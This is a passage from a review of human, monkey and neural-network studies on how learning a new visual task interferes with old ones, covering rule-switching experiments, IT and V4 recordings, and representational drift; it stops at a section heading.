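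The network alternated between an ordinary gradient step and a Hebbian step, and it kept its full accuracy on the first task after learning the second. When it also had the slow task signal and trained for only 200 trials per task, it did better after blocked than interleaved training, as people had. After interleaved training, it also made the same kinds of error as people, doing especially badly where the two tasks required different answers. Unlike people, it made fewer random errors after blocked training.

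The model shows that a simple mechanism could produce the human results, but it doesn't show that people use that mechanism. Flesch and colleagues designed it to explain a known pattern and compared it with the participants from 2018, so it hasn't yet predicted anything new about people. It needs a careful balance between the two kinds of learning step, and it forgot more as the blocks got longer. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) offers a rival explanation, based on memory for individual episodes, for why people learn sequences well in blocks.

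### Separate codes in the brain

In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (2022), the same group used brain imaging to look for separate task codes. People learned a version of the tree task in which a blue or orange frame replaced the garden. After blocked training, activity in frontal and parietal areas represented the two relevant features along roughly perpendicular directions. A change along one direction therefore need not affect the other task, as with changes in a readout's null space.

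These areas lie outside the ventral stream. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, cite evidence that early sensory areas keep a detailed code that doesn't depend on the task, while parietal cortex has simpler, task-specific codes. Visual cortex might therefore represent a tree in much the same way in both gardens, and later areas might pick out the feature that matters. The old rule would then survive without any special protection in visual cortex.

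The imaging result doesn't show that separate codes prevent forgetting, since people could have separate codes for other reasons. Holton and colleagues mention a study in which mice with more nearly perpendicular codes suffered less interference, but this result is also only a correlation.

### Plants on a ring

Holton and colleagues tested forgetting more directly. In a session of about 35 minutes, 305 adults learned task A, then task B, and were then retested on task A. Each task had six fictional plants. For each plant, people turned a dial to show where on a ring it grew in summer and then where it grew in winter, with feedback after each answer.

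They had to memorise the summer places, but the winter place was always at a fixed angle from the summer one, for example 120 degrees clockwise. Anyone who discovered this rule could work out the winter places. Task B had six new plants, and its rule depended on the condition:

- Same (103 people): the rule did not change.
- Near (101 people): the angle changed by 30 degrees.
- Far (101 people): the angle changed by 180 degrees.

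People were not told when a new task began. During the retest, people got feedback only on the summer places, so they couldn't relearn the winter rule from corrections. Each person was paired with a network that trained on the same plants and rules in the same order, but for longer.

Holton and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the error divided by 180 degrees, so random answers would score 50 per cent on average. They measured transfer as the change in winter accuracy from the end of task A to the first round of task B. For interference, they estimated how often each person used the rule from B during the retest on A. They took the angle *d* between each winter answer and the correct summer place, and fitted a mixture of two curves:

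*p*(*d*) = π *f*(*d* − rule B) + (1 − π) *f*(*d* − rule A).

The function *f* is a bell curve wrapped around a circle. The parameter π measures interference, from 0 for someone who always uses rule A to 1 for someone who always uses rule B.

People and networks both did better at the start of task B when its rule was the same or similar, and both used the wrong rule more often in the Near condition than in the Far one. A second sample of people showed the same results.

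However, the differences between conditions were much larger in networks than in people. When task B began, accuracy fell less in the Near condition than in the Far condition, by about 18 points in people and about 80 points in networks. At the retest, networks always used rule B in the Near condition and never in the Far condition, while interference in people differed by about 20 percentage points between the two.

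The interference figures leave out 28 people who kept using rule A throughout task B. This is reasonable, because they hadn't learned task B, so it couldn't interfere with what they had learned in task A. But 21 of the 28 were in the Near condition. They would probably have gone on using rule A in the retest, so including them would have made the human difference smaller.

In the Near condition, even complete interference lowers accuracy by only 17 points, because using rule B puts each winter answer 30 degrees from the right place. In the Far condition, the same mistake would put each answer on the opposite side of the ring and lower accuracy by all 100 points. A high interference score therefore means that the learner used the new rule, but not necessarily that its answers were far wrong.

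### Why the small change interferes more

The paired networks were linear, with two layers of weights and no step that sets negative sums to zero. Each plant had its own input unit, and the output was the coordinates of the plant's two places. For a plant at summer angle φ under rule *r*, the correct output is

(cos φ, sin φ, cos(φ + *r*), sin(φ + *r*)).

For any one rule, the correct outputs for all possible plants lie in a single plane within a four-dimensional space. If two rules differ by an angle δ, their planes are tilted by δ/2 from each other. The 180-degree change reverses the signs of the last two numbers, so the inner product of an output under rule A and one under rule B is

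cos(φ − φ′) − cos(φ − φ′) = 0.

The Far rule sounds like the opposite of the old one, but for the network the two have nothing in common.

Holton and colleagues then measured the angle between the planes that the two sets of plants occupied in the hidden layer.

| | Same | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rule | 0° | 30° | 180° |
| Angle between the planes of correct outputs | 0° | 15° | 90° |
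| Angle between the planes in the hidden layer | 0° | 0° | 90° |
| Rule the network used in the retest on A | A (unchanged) | B | A |

In the Near condition, the old output plane is nearly right for the new plants, so the network connects them to the hidden plane it already has. Reusing that plane is fast and explains the transfer. The network then corrects the remaining 15 degrees in the second layer of weights. It also uses those weights for the old plants, so its answers for them move to rule B as well. In the Far condition, the old plane doesn't help. The network's error stays level for a while as it develops a second plane, and it keeps the old one.

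The old and new plants have separate input units, so training on the new plants can't change the hidden activity for the old ones. The interference comes entirely from changes to the second layer, the readout that both sets share. In the image networks, by contrast, much of the damage came from a representation that changed while the readout stayed fixed.

Ramasesh and colleagues also found the worst forgetting at intermediate similarity in image networks, so the result has some support beyond this design. Holton and colleagues report that their main effects also held in networks with nonlinear units. But interference occurs in the Far condition in some other networks. In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) repeated the task on the same 305 schedules with recurrent networks, in which hidden units feed back into one another.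 A single network that started from very small weights showed interference in both the Near and the Far conditions, while a network with a separate group of units for each task showed little in either.

The result may also be specific to networks with two layers. *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks* (Bindra and Panwar, 2026) analyses what happens when a linear network learns to connect a new kind of input to a new kind of output. If the network has three or more layers and its weights meet certain conditions, every weight change that initially reduces the error also alters at least one old answer. There is a learning path that leaves the old answers unchanged, but it takes longer in deeper networks and with smaller initial weights. The lack of interference in the Far condition may therefore not extend to deep image networks, even though people's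 results resemble it.

### Lumpers and splitters

The average interference in the Near condition obscures differences between participants. In the retest, most people consistently used either rule A or rule B. Holton and colleagues call those who went back to rule A "splitters" and those who used rule B "lumpers". Of the 80 people analysed, 38 (47.5 per cent) were lumpers.

Holton and colleagues compared the participants with networks that started from weights of different sizes. Small starting weights lead to the rich regime, in which a network reshapes its hidden layer around the structure of the task. Large starting weights lead to the lazy regime, in which the hidden layer changes little and gives each plant a fairly distinct code.

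| | Splitters | Lumpers | Lazy networks | Rich networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference (π) | low | high | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Change in accuracy at the start of task B (points) | −21 | −6 | −43 | −17 |
| Accuracy on a plant that never got winter feedback (%) | 69 | 81 | 59 | 94 |
| Accuracy on the memorised summer places in task A (%) | 67 | 60 | 69 | 65 |
| Correct about which half of the session a plant first appeared in (%) | 90 | 76 | – | – |
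| Angle between the two tasks in the hidden layer | – | – | 75° | 0.5° |

Lumpers were better at applying a rule to plants they had not learned, and splitters were better at remembering individual plants, so it is unlikely that one group was simply paying more attention. Rich and lazy networks differed in the same ways. Networks with replay, elastic weight consolidation or separate modules matched the splitters less well, because splitters avoided interference but generalised poorly.

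The match between people and networks is in their patterns of behaviour. Nothing in the brain corresponds directly to the size of a network's starting weights. Holton and colleagues recorded no brain activity, so they can't tell whether lumpers had overlapping codes. They also classified people from a single task, and the same person might be a lumper in one task and a splitter in another.

Lumpers may not have forgotten anything. Nobody told participants that there were two tasks, so a lumper might have remembered the old rule but concluded that the planet had changed. Lumpers were also worse at recalling when each plant had first appeared, so some may have known both rules but not which one applied to which plant. Asking people at the end to state the rule from the first half of the session would help to distinguish these explanations from overwriting of the old rule.

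### How the two results fit together

Flesch and colleagues varied the order of training and kept the same pair of rules in each experiment. Holton and colleagues always trained in blocks and varied how similar the rules were. In the Flesch study, leafiness and branchiness are unrelated features and each garden had its own picture, so people had good reason to keep the two rules apart. In the Holton study, the plants on the ring had no such label, and the Near rule was easy to mistake for the old one. Across the two experiments, people therefore kept different, clearly marked rules apart and often merged similar, unmarked ones.

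The networks differed more between the two experiments than the people did. The tree networks saw the same kinds of image in both gardens but had to give different answers, so the tasks overlapped heavily. The ring networks had separate input units for each plant, so there could be no interference in the first layer. If a network forgets unrelated rules in one experiment and keeps them in the other, this difference in inputs may be the reason.

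The trade-off that Holton and colleagues found probably applies to any learner that uses one set of connections for two tasks. People seem to be better at deciding when to stop sharing connections. A person who enters a new garden can treat it as a new situation from the first trial, while nothing in training leads an ordinary network to use the garden picture until both gardens appear. The learners therefore differ in how they use context, but neither experiment suggests that human memory is generally immune to interference.

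### From rules to objects

Both experiments are less like everyday vision than their pictures make them seem. The participants could already see leaves, branches and plants, and had to learn how to respond to them. A lumper who misplaces a plant in winter can still recognise it. The ring networks received an arbitrary code for each plant instead of an image, so no two plants were more alike than any other two.

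Singh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Learn*, used a task closer to object recognition. They taught 242 people to recognise five families of artificial three-dimensional objects, where each family had a surname. People learned two families first and then one more at a time, by watching example objects rotate for 30 seconds. After each step, they saw other members of all the families learned so far, each for a fifth of a second, and chose the surname, so the test was class-incremental.

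The networks learned the same families from images, one after another. They had been pretrained on photographs, and only their final classification layers changed as they learned the families. Singh and colleagues compared all 60 possible teaching orders. The best orders for people were more similar to the best orders for networks than random orders were. Only about four people learned in each order, so the ranking for people is rough.

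The experiment suggests that some sequences are harder for both kinds of learner, which fits the shared dependence on similarity in the ring task. It doesn't show which learner forgets more, because it compares the orders and not how much each learner lost. People also saw the old families again in every test round, which may have refreshed their memory.

Bindra and Panwar tested their theory by training convolutional networks on photographs. The overlap between the old and new images in each part of a network before training predicted much of the interference that followed when they trained that part. But they had no human participants, so their result doesn't show whether people forget similar objects for the same reason.

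The other large gap is that people in the ring task returned to the old rule within the same session, before sleep or days of rest could strengthen their memory of it or a long absence could weaken it. Holton and colleagues suggest that replay and the strengthening of synapses may need more time than their task allowed. Retesting people the next day, along with a comparison group that had learned only task A, would show whether lumpers recover the old rule and how much of any loss comes from task B.

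## Recordings before and after learning: how much monkey visual cortex changes

If a person learns which trees to plant in a second garden and still plants the right ones in the first, the new rule could be stored almost anywhere in the brain. Recordings from monkeys can show whether learning changed the visual areas.

### Retuning and reweighting

*Asymmetric stimulus representations bias visual perceptual learning* (Laamerad, Awada and colleagues, 2024) uses the names retuning and reweighting for the two main hypotheses about how practice improves vision. Under retuning, practice changes how sensory neurons respond to the trained stimuli. Under reweighting, those neurons respond as before, but later areas change how much weight they give each one. In the readout formula *s* = *w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*, retuning changes *h* and reweighting changes *w*.

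Reweighting would protect old abilities, because a monkey can learn a new object by adding a new set of weights while the old weights still multiply the same activity. Retuning is riskier because it changes that activity. As in networks, an old score then stays the same only if the changes cancel out in the old readout.

Reweighting doesn't guarantee protection either. In the ring task, the networks' interference came entirely from readout weights that both tasks shared.

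In the McGovern Institute's *How visual learning happens in the brain*, the neuroscientist James DiCarlo explains the intuition behind reweighting: "You wouldn't want your whole visual system to become an elephant detector" just because you had learned to identify an elephant. He and his colleagues had therefore expected most of the change to happen after the visual areas.

Practice can also change the constant *b*, the criterion for choosing one answer over the other. Laamerad and colleagues trained 56 people for nine days to tell expanding patterns of dots from contracting ones. Participants improved on average, but those who practised with the longest and easiest displays went from a bias towards "contracting" to a bias towards "expanding". Of the learning rules the researchers simulated, only the one that adjusted the criterion alone reproduced these biases.

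*Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) reviews earlier evidence for both hypotheses. In support of reweighting, a decoder can identify objects from activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys that never trained on them. A model that changes only the readout from a fixed representation also matched, trial by trial, how people learn new objects. But many studies found that IT neurons became more selective for trained objects, while others found little or no change. Most of these studies used few electrodes and few animals, so they could easily have missed a small change spread over many neurons.

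### Eight objects in IT cortex

Sörensen and colleagues compared three macaques that had learned to identify eight objects, including an elephant, a car and a chair, with three that had not. In each training trial, a monkey saw an object for a tenth of a second, at a random size, position and angle against an unrelated background. It then touched one of two pictures to show which object it had seen. In the two monkeys whose training was recorded, performance leveled off after about 18,000 and 27,000 trials.

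The researchers measured accuracy as

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion to a position on a bell curve. Guessing gives a *d*′ of 0. The monkeys improved from 0.50 to 2.82 during training, and they also did well on 640 new pictures of the same objects.

To compare IT activity, the researchers showed these 640 pictures to both groups while the monkeys only had to keep their eyes still. They counted spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared. For every recording site, they calculated a selectivity index

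*S* = (*D* − *W*) / (*D* + *W*),

where *D* is the average difference between responses to two pictures of different objects, and *W* is the same for two pictures of one object. They also measured how strongly the population's activity patterns clustered by object, and how well a linear decoder could identify the objects from 159 sites.

| | Untrained monkeys | Trained monkeys | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
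| Selectivity of a typical site | 0.029 | 0.048 | 63% |
| Clustering by object | 0.079 | 0.112 | 41% |
| Decoding accuracy (*d*′) | 2.70 | 3.31 | 23% |

The increase in selectivity looks large because the starting value is small. An index of 0.029 means responses to different objects differed about 6 per cent more than responses to the same object, and 0.048 means about 10 per cent more. The decoder could match the trained monkeys' accuracy with IT activity from either group, but it needed about half as many sites from the trained group (73 compared with 142).

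The change was fairly specific to the trained objects. Decoding of those objects was 48 per cent better in a trained monkey than in an untrained one. For ten other objects, it was only 12 per cent better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison used only one monkey from each group.

Training also improved the decoding of an object's position and size, neither of which had affected the reward. This fits DiCarlo's suggestion that a change from learning to identify elephants might help with other things or make some of them harder to identify. The measurements showed no loss for the ten other objects, but those were new objects that the monkey had not learned earlier.

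The main weakness is that Sörensen and colleagues compared different animals, so they never saw any one monkey's IT cortex change. They did check that the differences between groups were larger than expected from ordinary variation between monkeys. A more lasting trace of training is also hard to date, because recording began six to eight months after training ended. The change may have lasted that long on its own, or continued use of the task may have maintained it.

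They conclude that IT changes moderately and that most of the learning happens in later areas. The recordings directly support the first claim. They didn't record from any later area, so they infer the second from the gap between a behavioural improvement of more than two units of *d*′ and an IT difference of 0.6. An untrained monkey would do badly at this task even with perfect object information in IT, because it has not learned which picture to choose. Something beyond IT must therefore change, but the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much.

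### Networks trained on the same objects

To find out why IT changed by this amount, Sörensen and colleagues trained networks on the monkeys' 800 training pictures. They started with networks pretrained on photographs, as a stand-in for an untrained adult monkey. In each network, they identified the layer that best predicted untrained IT responses, usually in the last third of the network. Then they replaced the output layer with a new one for the eight objects and let gradient descent change every weight.

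The researchers trained 660 networks, starting from 11 pretrained ones and using many different settings. Of these, 208 became about as accurate as the monkeys. The change in selectivity in the IT-like layer fell within the range measured in monkeys in 80 per cent of those 208 networks, the change in clustering in 61 per cent, and the change in decoding in 36 per cent. Only 59 networks matched on all three. Those 59 also best predicted the improvement in decoding position and size, a measure the researchers had not used to select them.

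Selectivity was the easiest measure to match, partly because the monkey data on it were imprecise. Plausible increases in selectivity ranged from roughly 30 to 100 per cent, compared with about 15 to 30 per cent for decoding.

The spread of activity for each object stayed about the same in the networks that matched on all three measures, but it grew in the other networks. The researchers took this measure from *A neural geometry approach comprehensively explains apparently conflicting models*, which identified a smaller spread as the main source of improvement in perceptual learning.

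According to the McGovern Institute, most of the change that allowed the networks to learn was outside the IT-like layer. The design makes this likely, because the new output layer had to learn everything from random weights. A monkey's later brain areas also have to learn what to do with the new objects, but they don't start from random weights.

Ordinary gradient descent has no built-in protection for old learning, yet with it a pretrained network can learn eight objects and change its IT-like layer only as much as monkeys' IT seems to change. This may be the most informative result about forgetting, because it means that small changes in IT are weak evidence for a special protective mechanism in the brain. The changes could be small because a learner that already has good visual features needs to adjust them only slightly.

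These networks were also trained sequentially, since they learned the eight objects without returning to their original photographs. Testing them again on the original categories, with the old output layer restored, would show how much forgetting accompanies a change in IT as large as the monkeys'. The match to monkeys alone can't show this, because training the new readout first produced matching networks about as often as training everything at once, even though Ramasesh and colleagues had found that starting with the readout reduces forgetting.

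### Hidden contours in V4

In *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) followed the same animals through learning. They implanted an array of 48 electrodes in area V4 of two macaques and taught the monkeys to find a hidden line. Two patches of short, randomly angled bars appeared for half a second. In one patch, three, five or seven neighbouring bars lined up to form a contour, and the monkey had to look towards that patch afterwards.

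The contour had the same orientation for 15 days, and the monkeys' accuracy rose and then levelled off. The researchers then rotated the contour by 90 degrees and kept it there for another six days. Accuracy fell at once to about its starting level and the monkeys had to learn again, so their skill was specific to the trained orientation.

The researchers divided the V4 responses into an early part, up to 95 milliseconds after the patches appeared, and a late part, from 95 to 500 milliseconds. Early activity should mostly reflect signals coming up from the eyes, while late activity also reflects feedback from higher areas. For each day, the researchers used a decoder to estimate how well the activity distinguished a contour from noise. With early activity, the decoder's accuracy was low and did not improve. With late activity, it rose until the last six days of training, when it levelled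 off. It fell when the researchers rotated the contour and rose again with practice. The improvement was in activity starting about 92 milliseconds after the patches appeared in one monkey and 109 milliseconds in the other.

Decoding improved with practice in V4 sites whether or not they preferred the trained orientation. In the monkey with enough orientation-selective sites to compare, it improved by 60 per cent in sites that preferred the contour's orientation and by 55 per cent in the others, not a reliable difference. In the second monkey, most sites had little or no orientation preference, and they improved too. If practice had retuned neurons to the trained orientation, the benefit should have been largest in neurons that preferred it.

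It is puzzling that a skill tied to one orientation should affect neurons with every preference. Guo and colleagues propose an explanation in four steps:

1. V4 receives stable signals from V1 and V2, which practice leaves unchanged.
2. These signals activate a group of neurons in a higher area that represents contours at the trained orientation. Practice has strengthened this group.
3. The group sends more feedback to V4, where it reaches neurons with many different preferences and strengthens the response to the contour.
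4. A contour at another orientation activates a different group that practice has not strengthened, so V4 gets no additional feedback.

The stable input determines which feedback is switched on. This arrangement would help an animal keep old abilities, because practice with a new contour would strengthen a new group in the higher area without changing V4's input or the old group. It would also fit the finding by Seitz and colleagues that training on one pattern disrupted learning of another only when the two had the same orientation and position. However, contours at similar angles might activate overlapping groups and still interfere with each other.

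Timing is only a rough guide to where a signal comes from, because late V4 activity can include slow signals from earlier areas and exchanges among V4 neurons. Guo and colleagues accept this and base their case for feedback on the fact that all kinds of neuron improved, which purely local changes would not easily explain. Better-directed attention might have the same effect, although it usually reaches V4 later, at about 170 milliseconds. Guo and colleagues did not record from the higher area that is supposed to send the feedback.

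The early response also may not be as stable as it looks. V4 neurons begin to respond about 70 milliseconds after an image appears, so a window that ends at 95 milliseconds includes only about the first 25 milliseconds of their activity. The neurons fire few spikes in that time and the contour signal is weak, so a small early improvement would be hard to detect.

Guo and colleagues cite studies showing that contour training also recruits more neurons in V1, where the contour signals appear late in the response. Those signals nearly disappear when researchers inactivate V4, as the feedback explanation predicts. But some changes in V1 after training on simpler patterns persist under anaesthesia, which suggests that connections within V1 changed. Guo and colleagues therefore limit their explanation to tasks that require combining information across the visual field.

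### Neurons that did change their tuning

Judging contrast requires no such combination, and V4 neurons changed their tuning as monkeys learned to do it. Sanayei, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual learning of fine contrast discrimination changes neuronal tuning and population coding*, recorded from two macaques for 21 and 25 days. The monkeys saw a pattern at 30 per cent contrast and then judged whether a second pattern had higher or lower contrast. As they got better at the hardest comparisons, such as 30 per cent against 29 or 31, the neurons' responses came to change more steeply with contrast around 30 per cent. In one monkey, the contrast that produced half the maximum response also moved towards 30 per cent.

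A standard curve for these responses shows why such a change could be costly. In a simple version, a neuron's response as a share of its maximum is

*R*(*c*) = *c*² / (*c*² + *C*²),

where *c* is the contrast and *C* is the contrast that gives half the maximum. Suppose practice moves *C* from 60 to 30 per cent.

| Difference in response between | *C* = 60 | *C* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 and 31 per cent contrast | 2.1% of maximum | 3.3% of maximum |
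| 59 and 61 per cent contrast | 1.7% of maximum | 1.1% of maximum |

The neuron gets better at the trained comparison and worse at a similar one it used to do well. Other neurons could make up for the loss. The experiment couldn't have shown whether the monkeys themselves got worse at the similar comparison, because they always compared the second pattern with 30 per cent.

Tuning for orientation and the fineness of the pattern did not change, so the retuning was limited to the feature that mattered. The retuning may also have been partly due to feedback. In one monkey, Sanayei and colleagues analysed activity from 158 milliseconds onwards, well into what Guo and colleagues call the late response. In the other, they analysed about a quarter of a second of activity starting at 30 milliseconds, which included both early and late activity.

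Practice at judging the orientation of noisy stripes also made single V4 neurons better at distinguishing the trained patterns. *Perceptual learning of simple stimuli modifies stimulus representations* (Adab, Popivanov and colleagues, 2014) reports this result and extends the work to the back of IT.

Learning can also happen without any visible retuning. In Wang and Dragoi (2015), *Rapid learning in visual cortical networks*, two monkeys saw a new image in each session and learned to detect small rotations of it. Within about 90 minutes, the smallest rotation they could reliably detect fell from 19 degrees to 4.5. V4 neurons fired at the same average rate as before and did not distinguish the rotations any better, but their spikes became more synchronized with a slow rhythm, of four to eight cycles per second, in the surrounding tissue. Retuning may need days of practice, or this kind of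 learning may not require it.

### Shapes, cats and dogs

Learning can change the form of an IT neuron's tuning without making the neuron more selective. In *Development of monotonic neuronal tuning in the monkey inferotemporal cortex*, Suzuki and Tanaka (2011) trained two monkeys on nine animal-like figures, divided into three groups of three. The monkeys first learned to distinguish figures from different groups, which took up to two months. Learning to distinguish the similar figures within a group took another three or four months.

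After this fine training, the responses of IT neurons more often rose or fell steadily as a figure's shape changed in one direction, though their tuning was no sharper. A neuron that responds most to an intermediate shape can respond equally to two very different shapes, so a steady rise or fall gives later areas a less ambiguous signal.

The order of the recordings makes this experiment especially relevant to forgetting. One monkey trained on the coarse task and then the fine one. The other learned the fine task first, then did only the coarse task for three months before the second set of recordings. In that monkey, the tuning seemed to become less steady again, as if the retuning had partly faded without practice. But the difference was small, and on one of the two measures it was well within chance. Testing the monkey's fine discrimination after those three months would have shown whether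 the skill had faded too.

The monkeys trained on the coarse task before the fine one, and they still did the coarse task well during the fine period, scoring 98 and 89 per cent correct. But they had kept practising it in separate blocks throughout, so this is retention under interleaved training.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced neural plasticity in monkey TE compared to TEO during learning*, recorded from TEO and TE, an earlier and a later part of IT, as two monkeys learned to sort pictures that blended cats and dogs. At first, TEO carried more information about the categories than TE. Over nine days in one monkey and five in the other, the information in TE increased until it exceeded the information in TEO, which stayed about the same. Decoding from TE also improved for blends not used to fit the decoder.

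This is better evidence of change than a comparison of trained and untrained animals, because it follows the same monkeys from the first day. But the increase came mainly from stronger responses to dog-like pictures, and some of it may reflect differences in reward. One monkey could earn juice only on dog trials, and the other got more juice for dogs to make up for a longer wait.

### Changes that damage an old response

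The clearest case of destructive retuning in IT occurred without training. In 2008 Nuo Li and James DiCarlo showed monkeys objects and, whenever an animal looked towards an object at one position, swapped it for a different object during the eye movement. Within an hour, IT neurons that preferred one of the two objects began to lose that preference at the altered position, but not at others.

The visual system seems to treat images seen in quick succession as views of the same object, which they usually are. Here, this made neurons worse at separating two objects. Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, modelled this kind of change in single neurons and used the model to predict how altered visual experience affects people's ability to recognise objects.

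New experience can therefore quickly undo earlier learning in adult IT cortex if the two conflict. This is closer to catastrophic forgetting than anything in the training studies, although it affected only a specific pair of objects at a specific position. Outside the experiment, the animal returns to its old visual experience as soon as it looks around the room.

### Motion in areas MT and LIP

Outside the ventral stream, David Freedman and John Assad in 2006 compared two brain areas in monkeys they had taught to sort directions of motion into two arbitrary categories. The middle temporal area (MT) is a visual area that responds to the direction of motion. The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is a later area, in a part of the brain involved in decisions and eye movements. LIP neurons came to reflect the categories, while MT neurons continued to reflect direction and carried little information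 about category.

*Choice-correlated activity fluctuations underlie learning of neuronal category representation* classified the tuning of 67 MT neurons and 156 LIP neurons from monkeys trained to categorise motion. In MT, 91 per cent of neurons responded purely to direction. In LIP, 70 per cent did, and a further 18 per cent had mixed direction and category tuning.

Freedman and Assad then moved the boundary between the categories and retrained the monkeys, and the category signals in LIP moved to the new boundary. This looks like overwriting, but it happened downstream of the visual area, not within it. The change was appropriate because some of the same motions now required a different answer and the monkeys had no cue to keep the old rule available. Earlier training can still leave a trace in LIP. *Low-dimensional encoding of decisions in parietal cortex reflects long-term training history*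 compared monkeys that performed the same motion tasks and found that their LIP activity differed according to what they had learned before.

### Small changes and old abilities

Across these experiments, the later stages usually changed more. TE changed more than TEO, and LIP more than MT. V4's earliest responses to contours seemed stable, but practice with contrast and with the orientation of noisy stripes changed V4 neurons. This pattern would protect general vision, because many abilities depend on the early areas. The location of the change alone can't explain why monkeys would forget less, though, because image networks also change mostly in their later layers and still forget.

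None of these experiments tested an animal on an older task after it had learned a newer one and stopped practising the older one, which is how the network experiments measure forgetting.

| Recordings | Area | Main change | What happened to older learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sörensen and colleagues | IT | slightly more object information | the monkeys knew the task from other sets of pictures, with no retest on those |
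| Guo and colleagues | V4 | stronger late responses | no return to the first orientation after the second |
| Sanayei and colleagues | V4 | steeper contrast tuning | followed a single task |
| Wang and Dragoi | V4 | closer timing with a slow rhythm | new images in each session |
| Suzuki and Tanaka | IT | steadier tuning to shape | practice on the older task continued |
| Wang and colleagues | TEO and TE | more category information in TE | followed a single task |

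Guo and colleagues fitted a new decoder for each day, and Sörensen and colleagues fitted separate decoders for trained and untrained monkeys. These diagnostic readouts can't detect readout misalignment, which accounted for much of the forgetting inside networks. A small average change in activity doesn't rule out misalignment either, because misalignment depends on the direction of the change relative to the old readout.

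Guo and colleagues needed only one more session to test forgetting properly. Their monkeys had learned one orientation and then another, and the electrodes were still in place. Showing the first orientation again without rewards would have revealed how much of the skill remained after six days of practice on the second. Applying the decoder from day 15 to the activity recorded in that session would have shown whether the old readout still worked on V4's signals, at least at the sites that recorded reliably throughout.

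## Recordings over weeks: stable neurons, drifting codes and stable sight

If a decoder trained on earlier recordings fails on new ones, that is evidence that learning disrupted the signals only if they would have stayed the same without learning. This is hard to check because it requires following the same neurons for weeks, and electrodes shift slightly in the tissue and lose them.

### Single neurons in monkey temporal cortex

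For *Long-Term Stability of Visual Pattern Selective Responses of Monkey Temporal Lobe Neurons* (2009), Bondar, Leopold and colleagues implanted bundles of 64 fine wires in two macaques, in area TE in one monkey and in the nearby superior temporal sulcus in the other. In every session the monkeys looked at a spot while the same 65 familiar pictures of faces, animals, plants and other things appeared behind it. They spent the rest of the day in group housing, with toys, food and other monkeys to look at.

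The researchers tracked 69 neurons across at least two sessions, most of them for a week or less and a few for more than two weeks, up to a maximum of 17 days. The picture on the screen explained much of the variation in a neuron's response, while the day of recording generally explained less than 1 per cent. The researchers also correlated each neuron's responses to all 65 pictures, including their timing, between its first and last sessions. The median correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.31 for two different neurons on the same wire and 0.18 for neurons on different wires. They matched neurons across days by the shape and timing of their spikes, not by their preferred pictures, so the matching did not guarantee similar responses.

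Bondar and colleagues note that their method could miss changes smaller than the differences between a neuron's responses to different pictures. Such small changes can matter to a readout that adds up many neurons' responses. For example, if 100 neurons' responses each vary randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 10. If every neuron's average response rises by 0.1, the sum rises by 10, enough to change many decisions. If each average instead rises or falls by 0.1 at random, the sum typically moves by only about 1. Stable single neurons are therefore good evidence against a large reshuffling of the code, but they don't prove that an old readout would still work.

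*Longitudinal Single-Unit Recording in the Macaque Face Patch System*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of Maryland, reports even longer stability in AF, one of several patches of temporal cortex that respond mainly to faces. Neurons in AF changed very little over weeks and months, and in some cases a year. They also changed little while a monkey trained intensively to recognise individual faces. This is some of the best evidence that a primate can learn about a kind of image without altering the neurons that seem specialised for it.

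### Faces that become familiar

Neurons in another face patch, AM, do change as new pictures become familiar. In *Progressive neuronal plasticity in primate visual cortex during stimulus familiarization*, Koyano, Esch and colleagues (2023) followed 139 AM neurons in two macaques for 7 to 37 days. They showed the monkeys 120 new pictures of faces and whole monkeys, mixed with 60 pictures each animal had already seen hundreds of times. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a spot.

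At first, neurons kept firing after their initial response to new pictures. This late activity, 200 to 500 milliseconds after a picture appeared, faded over days and weeks. The early response stayed about the same, apart from a small increase for some pictures, and the neurons kept their preferences among the pictures. After four weeks, the population's late response had changed significantly for 32 per cent of the new pictures but had hardly changed for the familiar ones.

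Koyano and colleagues described the fading with the curve

*r*(*d*) = *a* + *b* e^(−(*d* − 1)/τ),

where *d* is the day, *a* is the level at which the response settles and τ is the time by which about 63 per cent of the decline has happened. The median τ was 4.2 days. It varied widely between neurons, from about two days to more than 20, but a given neuron changed at similar rates for different pictures. These figures come from the 16 per cent of neuron-picture pairs that changed clearly and fitted the curve well.

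Extra showings made little difference. Pictures shown 40 times a day had a median τ of 3.3 days, compared with 4.2 days for those shown ten times a day. If the number of showings had determined the rate, fading would have been four times as fast for the pictures shown 40 times. Something that happens once a day, perhaps during sleep, seems to limit the change.

Learning seems to have left older responses unchanged, but Koyano and colleagues identified neurons across days partly by their steady responses to the familiar pictures, so they could have excluded a neuron whose responses to those pictures had changed. The monkeys also kept seeing the familiar pictures during most of the recordings. The evidence for the fading is stronger. New pictures introduced halfway through again caused strong late responses, so the neurons had not simply become less active or dropped out of the recording.

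### What counts as drift

Representational drift is a gradual change in the neural activity for a task while performance on that task stays the same. Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, add that the change must accumulate and not return to where it started. These conditions separate drift from two other kinds of change:

| | Does the change accumulate? | Does performance change? |
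|---|---|---|
| Representational drift | yes | no |
| Learning or forgetting | yes | yes |
| Passing noise | no | not lastingly |

Researchers distinguish drift from passing noise by comparing recordings made different lengths of time apart. Passing noise includes shifts in attention, in how excitable neurons are and in how reliably synapses release their chemical signals. If a neuron's response varies independently each day around a fixed average, with variance σ², the expected squared difference between any two days is 2σ², however far apart they are. If the response instead moves each day by a random step of variance σ² from the previous day's value, the expected squared difference grows with time, reaching *n*σ² after *n* days.

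By this definition, the fading in AM is probably learning, since it gives the brain a signal that a picture is familiar. The definition is hard to apply strictly because it requires the animal to receive the same input and behave the same way on both occasions, which rarely happens.

### Drift in primates

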